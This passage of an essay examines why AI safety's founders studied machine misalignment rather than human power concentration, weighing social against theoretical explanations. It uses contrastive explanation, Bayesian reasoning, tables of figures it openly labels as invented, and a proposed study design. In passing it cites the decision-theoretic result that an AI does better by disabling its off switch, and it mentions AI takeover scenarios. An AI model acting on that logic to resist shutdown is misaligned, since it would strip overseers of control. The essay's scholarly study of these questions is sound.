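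Events at OpenAI fit the dates better. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, but within days he returned and most of the board left. The founders had relied on the company's unusual structure to keep one person from controlling it, and the structure had failed its first serious test. The emails about dictatorship became public a year later. People in the field were reading them, since the LessWrong member who compiled the collection called them "really valuable". However, the publication dates of the three works don't show that these events inspired any of them.

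New people may have brought the subject with them. Kulveit's group worked outside the organisations that 80,000 Hours lists as interested in the problem, and *The Intelligence Curse* was also written outside them. But the old network took part as well. Carl Shulman, whom Omohundro had credited in 2008 with an idea about deterrence, co-wrote a paper on how AI could lock in a regime. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI board member, helped Hadshar with her guide. Concern also extended beyond this network. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts from companies, governments and universities, includes the comment that power centralisation is "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

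The field's donors did not block the change. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied to Hadshar's post that the risk from power concentration seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover, and that the field's historical focus on misalignment might not have "held up". They invited people to apply for funding to work on power concentration and hoped that ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that donors will not pay for research on power. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that donors will not pay for research on their own power, because the new research is mostly about heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, and a charitable foundation can fund that without inviting questions about its own influence.

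The founders' backgrounds and the theory of rational agents had not changed by 2025, so neither can explain the change on its own. The timing somewhat supports the reasons people gave for ranking misalignment first. If those reasons had only been a cover for self-interest, the neglect of power concentration should have continued even after better-behaved AI weakened them. Instead, the neglect began to end, though slowly and only partly, since 80,000 Hours still ranks a takeover by AI above one by people.

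The same dates also fit a social explanation based on experience. People who had grown up in stable democracies and admired the leaders of AI companies had less reason to fear a human ruler in 2015 than they did after watching the struggle for control of OpenAI. On this account, the danger became believable once it involved people they knew. AI became more obedient during the same few years that its owners became more alarming, and both changes would have led researchers to take up power concentration at about the time they did.

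## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart

People who disagree about why AI safety's founders studied misalignment are often answering different questions. Some are explaining why the founders worried about AI when most programmers and philosophers of their generation didn't. Others are explaining why the founders wrote about disobedient machines rather than ambitious people using AI. The same cause may explain only one of these.

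### Misalignment rather than what?

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone from the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India had a famine that year and not in other years, while the lack of stored food explains why India had one and other countries didn't. But if Egypt had no stored food either, the lack of it can't explain why India had a famine and Egypt didn't. On Lipton's account, a good explanation cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

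The question "Why misalignment and not nothing?" compares the founders with other educated people of their time. Most of them did not belong to a circle that discussed superintelligent machines, and most of those who knew expected utility theory had not applied it to such machines, so both the circle and the theory can help answer the question.

The formal-lineage explanation has more trouble explaining why the field studies misalignment and not power concentration. The calculation that gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch also gives a president a reason to abolish elections, so the theory alone can't explain the focus on machines. That focus could have come from other ideas, such as the version of the theory the founders learned, in which the agent was a computer, or their forecast that the first self-improving AI would quickly overpower everyone. It could also have come from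 friends who already talked about machines. A social explanation is more likely to be right here than for the other question, but explanations from ideas remain plausible.

Yudkowsky's change of mind also raises the question of why he came to fear superintelligent machines after welcoming them. Lipton observes that we would ideally compare a case with the same case had the effect not occurred, but since that is impossible, we use a similar case instead. Someone who changes his mind comes close to the ideal, because a historian can compare the same person with and without the belief. Yudkowsky's background and much of his circle stayed the same while his picture of an intelligent machine changed. But he also grew older and read other things, and Lipton concedes that real cases seldom differ in only one respect.

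Philosophers also argue about which comparisons a historian may make. *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* defends the Edinburgh sociologists against Tosh and Lewens, who accused them of restricting the comparisons too much. In the dispute about AI safety, each side can choose the comparison that suits it. A critic who asks only about power concentration will tend to find social causes, while a safety researcher who asks only why Yudkowsky became afraid will tend to credit the theory.

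### When one cause works through another

Even with an agreed comparison, the two explanations may not be rivals. Social position could affect the choice of a problem in two ways:

- Directly: social position → problem
- Through a chain: social position → theory → problem

Suppose social context leads people to worry about misalignment only by exposing them to certain ideas. People in certain circles learn about rational agents, and anyone who learns about them tends to worry about misalignment. Both explanations are then true. Similarly, a child whose parents can afford piano lessons may become a pianist because of both the lessons and the money, so there is no point in asking which was the real cause.

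If social position also directly affects what people study, it confounds the effect of the theory. People in the circle would be more likely to know the theory and also more likely to study misalignment for other reasons, so the theory would look more influential than it was. Influence could also run from problem to theory, as in MacKenzie's account of Pearson. People who already feared machines could have taken up expected utility because it helped them argue.

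The following figures are invented. They show the percentage of researchers who choose to work on misalignment, where "insiders" belong to the founders' circle.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in decision theory | 80 | 70 |
| Not trained in it | 50 | 40 |

Training raises the figure from 50 to 80 per cent among insiders and from 40 to 70 per cent among outsiders, a gain of 30 percentage points in both groups. Being an insider adds 10 points, with or without training.

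A historian who had only the totals would get different answers. Suppose 80 of 100 insiders and 20 of 100 outsiders have the training. Then 74 insiders and 46 outsiders choose misalignment, a difference of 28 points. Of these, 10 come directly from belonging to the circle, and 18 arise because insiders are more likely to have the training (a 60-point difference in training, times 0.3). If the circle led them to the training, its whole effect is 28 points, nearly as large as training's 30-point effect. A critic could report the 28 and a safety researcher the 10, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

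The founders' case is less informative, because it fills only one cell of the table. Comparing trained insiders with untrained outsiders gives 80 against 40 per cent, but those figures don't show how much of the 40-point difference comes from the theory and how much from the circle. People who had only the training or only the circle, such as Hanson, Drexler and Russell in 1995, are therefore useful evidence, although their cases are messy.

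The two causes may also work only in combination. Suppose 80 per cent of trained insiders chose to study misalignment and only 10 per cent of everyone else did. Taking away either the training or the circle would remove 70 points, so the whole effect could be attributed to either one. If the founders' circle and their theory worked together like this, no percentage would correctly describe the theory's share of the cause.

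### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Historians can ask how strongly each document favours one explanation over the other, even though a dozen founders are too few for meaningful percentages. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the document if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. Multiplying the odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

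In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) recommend using explicit Bayesian analysis in process tracing, where researchers look for evidence of the steps between a cause and its result in a particular case. Their appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, applies the method to Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites.

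Yudkowsky recalls that he recognised the danger after he began to picture an AI as a model of the world plus a utility function. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that he would tell such a story if the theory moved him, and a 20 per cent chance if his circle did. The ratio is 3, so someone who began at even odds should now be 75 per cent confident that the theory moved him. But he wrote the story years later, when he was known for the theory, and people tend to remember their lives as leading to what they now believe. If that raises the chance of his telling the story when his circle moved him from 20 to 40 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the confidence to 60 per cent.

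Critics often mention that Yudkowsky and Bostrom are both white men, which is weak evidence for the social explanation because most people in their fields were too. If the probability of this fact were 65 per cent under the social explanation and 60 per cent under the formal-lineage explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 1.08, and someone who started at even odds would give the social explanation a probability of 52 per cent. Defenders of the formal-lineage explanation also favour a weak piece of evidence, the large amount of expected utility theory in the founders' papers. Someone who feared machines for social reasons would probably have used the same theory to write about that fear.

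The method compares hypotheses that can't be true together, but "the theory mattered" and "the circle mattered" could both be true. There are at least three more precise possibilities: the theory would have been enough without the circle, the circle would have been enough without the theory, or the founders needed both. Suppose these three start out equally likely, and the probability that Yudkowsky would tell the story he does is 60 per cent under the first and third but 20 per cent under the second. Given his story, the first and third each have a probability of 43 per cent, and the second has 14 per cent. His recollection is therefore evidence against the circle having been enough without the theory, but it can't show whether the theory would have been enough without the circle. To find that out, a historian needs evidence about people who had the same theory but different friends.

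All these probabilities are guesses, and two careful people could guess differently. Writing them down at least shows where they disagree. It also discourages counting the same evidence twice, as when someone treats a memoir and a later interview about the memoir as independent sources.

### Six tests

The most useful evidence about the Weimar physicists, Pearson and the men's universities came from dates, people who lacked one of the suspected causes, and sudden changes in researchers' surroundings. The table applies these and other methods to AI safety.

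| Test | The formal-lineage explanation predicts | The social-position explanation predicts | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fear of machines soon after learning the theory | Fear soon after joining the circle | Lineage: fear that came before the theory. Position: years in the circle without fear |
| Private records | Letters that work through the same arguments as the papers | Letters about donors, allies or status that the papers leave out | Lineage: admissions that the arguments came after the choice. Position: frank letters with no such motives |
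| Independent discovery | People with the theory find the problem without the circle | People like the founders find it without the theory | Lineage: many trained outsiders who never see it. Position: many similar people who never see it |
| Matched comparison | Within one circle, people with the theory worry more | Among people with one theory, those in the circle worry more | Either: no difference |
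| Funding shocks | Groups that lose donors shrink but keep their topics | Groups that lose donors change their topics | Lineage: topics that follow the money. Position: topics that survive the loss |
| Citation tracing | The earliest works on misalignment draw on decision theory | The earliest works draw on friends, whatever theory those friends hold | Lineage: the theory appears only in later works. Position: heavy use of distant theorists from the start |

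Some data exist for all six tests, though each can mislead.

| Test | Data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dated mailing-list messages, essays and papers | The theory and the circle may have arrived together |
| Private records | The OpenAI emails; few letters from the first founders | The owners choose what to release, and people misjudge their own motives |
| Independent discovery | Wiener's article of 1960 and Russell's textbook of 1995 | Discoverers may share a background, and history forgets people who found nothing |
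| Matched comparison | Careers of Hanson, Drexler, Critch and others; expert surveys | There are few cases, and the labels are easy to move |
| Funding shocks | Grant lists and conference papers around the collapse of FTX | Other donors may replace the money |
| Citation tracing | Reference lists of papers and books | Authors cite respectable sources after the fact, and forum posts cite little |

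Timing is probably the best test for the first founders, because so much of their writing is public and dated. Funding shocks, such as the collapse of FTX, provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, but only for later researchers. They also test only the part of the social explanation that concerns donors, not the parts that concern class or race.

Citations are a noisy sign of what influenced an author, which is partly why Roytburg and Miller studied who wrote papers together instead of who cited whom. Omohundro's credit to von Neumann is more useful than an ordinary citation because he said which step of his argument came from von Neumann.

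Independent discovery has a similar weakness as evidence. Wiener can't have got the idea from the founders' circle, but the newsletter *Measure for Measure* points out that researchers who work independently can still depend on the same background knowledge. Wiener and Yudkowsky both lived in societies with computers, game-playing programs and stories about disobedient machines. Their discoveries are therefore weaker evidence that the theory was unnecessary than discoveries from two unrelated cultures would be.

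Matched comparisons also need a clear outcome. Ylikoski adopts a distinction between accepting a theory (treating it as true) and pursuing it (only working with it). A researcher may think power concentration is the greater danger and still work on misalignment because that is where the jobs are. A comparison can use opinion surveys to measure acceptance and publication lists to measure pursuit.

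Experts can consider a risk severe even when few people work on it. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe and gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Yet 80,000 Hours could find only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. The experts came from a much wider group than AI safety, so many of them may never have been in a position to choose between working on this risk and another. But the gap suggests that, by 2025, doubts about the danger were not the main reason so few people worked on it.

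The survey data are public, so a historian could check whether experts with similar training but different backgrounds ranked the risks differently. The answers aren't fully independent, because the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and could revise their own. The survey is also from 2025, so it can't show what anyone believed in 2000.

### Could AI safety have gone otherwise?

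Every explanation of the founders' choice implies a claim about what would have happened without the cause it proposes. Philosophers have debated a general version of this question. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached the same results. Inevitabilists think it would have, while contingentists think an equally successful science could have reached different results.

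Hacking took a middle position, which Joseph Martin describes in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* Hacking thought that history and culture help determine which questions scientists ask, but that once scientists have asked a question, the answer they get from nature is in some sense inevitable. The physicist Sheldon Glashow expected intelligent aliens to find the same laws as we have, but Hacking wondered how anyone could know that aliens would be interested in the structure of the proton.

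The off-switch calculation fits Hacking's position well. Anyone who sets up the problem with the same assumptions will find that the machine does better by disabling the switch, whatever their class or sex. But social context could still affect whether anybody in the 2000s would set up that problem and not the one about the president. A social explanation of why people asked the question is therefore compatible with a mathematical explanation of the answer.

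Martin also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Beatty. An outcome may be contingent upon earlier conditions, meaning that different conditions would have produced a different outcome, or contingent in itself, meaning that even the same conditions could have produced a different one. Both explanations of AI safety make claims of the first kind and give luck little role. This is a serious omission because the field had perhaps a dozen founders, and one of them credited his change of mind partly to a science-fiction story he was trying to write.

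Katherina Kinzel, in *State of the field*, shows that inevitabilists and contingentists disagree less than they seem to. Inevitabilists usually mean that a result was inevitable given certain conditions, and contingentists that it depended on certain conditions. Someone who says that anybody with the theory of rational agents would have discovered misalignment is also saying that the discovery depended on the theory. The two camps still disagree about which conditions mattered, which is the old dispute between internalists and externalists.

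Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle the dispute between inevitabilists and contingentists. Inevitabilists challenge their opponents to produce a successful alternative science. Contingentists usually reply with an idea that was abandoned early, and inevitabilists answer that the idea would have failed or that scientists had good reasons to drop it. In AI safety, contingentists have a better reply than usual. In 1986 Drexler described rulers who no longer needed their people, and since 2025 researchers have built a research programme on that danger, so the abandoned question was worth asking. An inevitabilist can still say that nobody could have made progress on it until AI systems were good enough to study.

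*Experimenting with the scientific past* (Radick 2016) describes a test of one such alternative. Weldon, Pearson's ally, thought that Mendel's followers paid too little attention to how a gene's effects depend on its surroundings. He died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished, and the Mendelians won. To explore what a Weldonian biology might have been like, Gregory Radick and two colleagues at Leeds designed an introductory course that emphasized a gene's surroundings and treated Mendel's peas as a special case. About 30 students took it, and a similar number took an ordinary genetics course. Both groups began with similar beliefs about how strongly genes determine a person's traits. By the end, students on the Weldonian course thought genes determined traits less strongly than they had before, while the other students' beliefs had not changed.

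The comparison had serious faults, which Radick acknowledges. The Weldonian students were mostly studying philosophy and the other group biology. The Weldonian students also had a different teacher, and nine lectures instead of more than thirty. A similar experiment on AI safety could avoid these faults. A university could randomly assign students to one of four short courses on the dangers of AI. Each course would either include or leave out expected utility theory, and its main example would be either a machine that resists its off switch or a ruler with an obedient army of machines. Afterwards the students would choose a topic for a research proposal.

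Randomly assigning students to theories would prevent their social position from influencing which theory they learned. If expected utility led students to focus on machines even when the main example was a human ruler, the formal-lineage explanation would gain considerable support. If only the example mattered, the founders' choice would look more like a result of where they met the theory than of the theory itself. The experiment would work better with students who had heard little about AI safety, though such students are getting harder to find.

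Radick also draws on the historian Peter Bowler's idea that a different past might have contained much the same discoveries in a different order. Bowler thinks biology without Darwin's *Origin of Species* would eventually have had roughly the same parts, but with different ones at the centre. The same may be true of AI safety. A field founded by political scientists would probably have noticed misalignment eventually, but might have treated it as one of several ways a dictator's plans could go wrong.

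### A study to run now

A historian could combine archives, interviews and publications in one study, as long as it includes people who did not become famous. The study could start with everyone who wrote more than a set number of messages to the SL4 mailing list before 2008. A comparison group could come from encryption mailing lists and from authors in AI and decision theory during the same years. Choosing people by a rule would keep the sample from favoring those who, like Hanson, are remembered because they disagreed.

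One team would record each person's training and contacts from CVs, university records and early messages, without knowing what the person later worked on. A second team, without knowing the person's background, would record which problems the person later wrote about. This would stop anyone from moving Hanson to a different cell of the table to suit the argument.

Silva and Oduro are a useful model for the second team because they treated their definitions as the main design decision. But they placed each paper in exactly one class, and a study of problem choice should allow several. Its coders would also have to record why an author took up a problem, because the reason isn't always clear from the topic.

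*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of research on making chatbots flatter their users less. Some researchers might do this work because they worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI, and others for different reasons. The coders would also need to include forum posts, since the founders published so little at conferences.

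Interviews could fill some of the gaps. The interviewer would ask when people first encountered the theory, the social circle and the problem before asking for their reasons, and then check the dates against old messages. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) shows that researchers will take part in this kind of work, since 93 experts in AI safety and ethics answered its survey without pay. But it recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and more than 90 per cent of its participants lived in North America or Europe. A study of why people enter a field also has to find people who considered entering it but didn't.

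The study would need many people to detect a small effect. If the true percentages matched the invented table and each cell held 50 people, the estimated effect would be 30 points for training and 10 points for the circle, each give or take about 13. The historian therefore couldn't rule out that the circle had no effect. Cutting the margin to about 6 points would take 200 people in each cell, or 800 in all. The early circle may not have had enough members, in which case the study would have to include people who joined later, when the field already had a reputation and money.

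Before anyone looked at the results, a defender of each explanation would help to write down what would count as failure, as Silva and Oduro did for their study. For example, the two sides might agree on these rules:

- The formal-lineage explanation fails if, within the circle, people with the theory were no more likely to choose misalignment than people without it.
- The social-position explanation fails if, among people with the theory, members of the circle were no more likely to choose misalignment than outsiders.
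- The chain gains support if most people joined the circle first, learned the theory there and only then took up the problem.
- The view that the founders needed both gains support if training made a much larger difference inside the circle than outside it.

They would also have to agree on how small a difference counts as no difference, and how precise an estimate must be before it can count as a failure. The study would apply the same rules to power concentration, because whatever led people to study misalignment may not be what kept them from studying power concentration.
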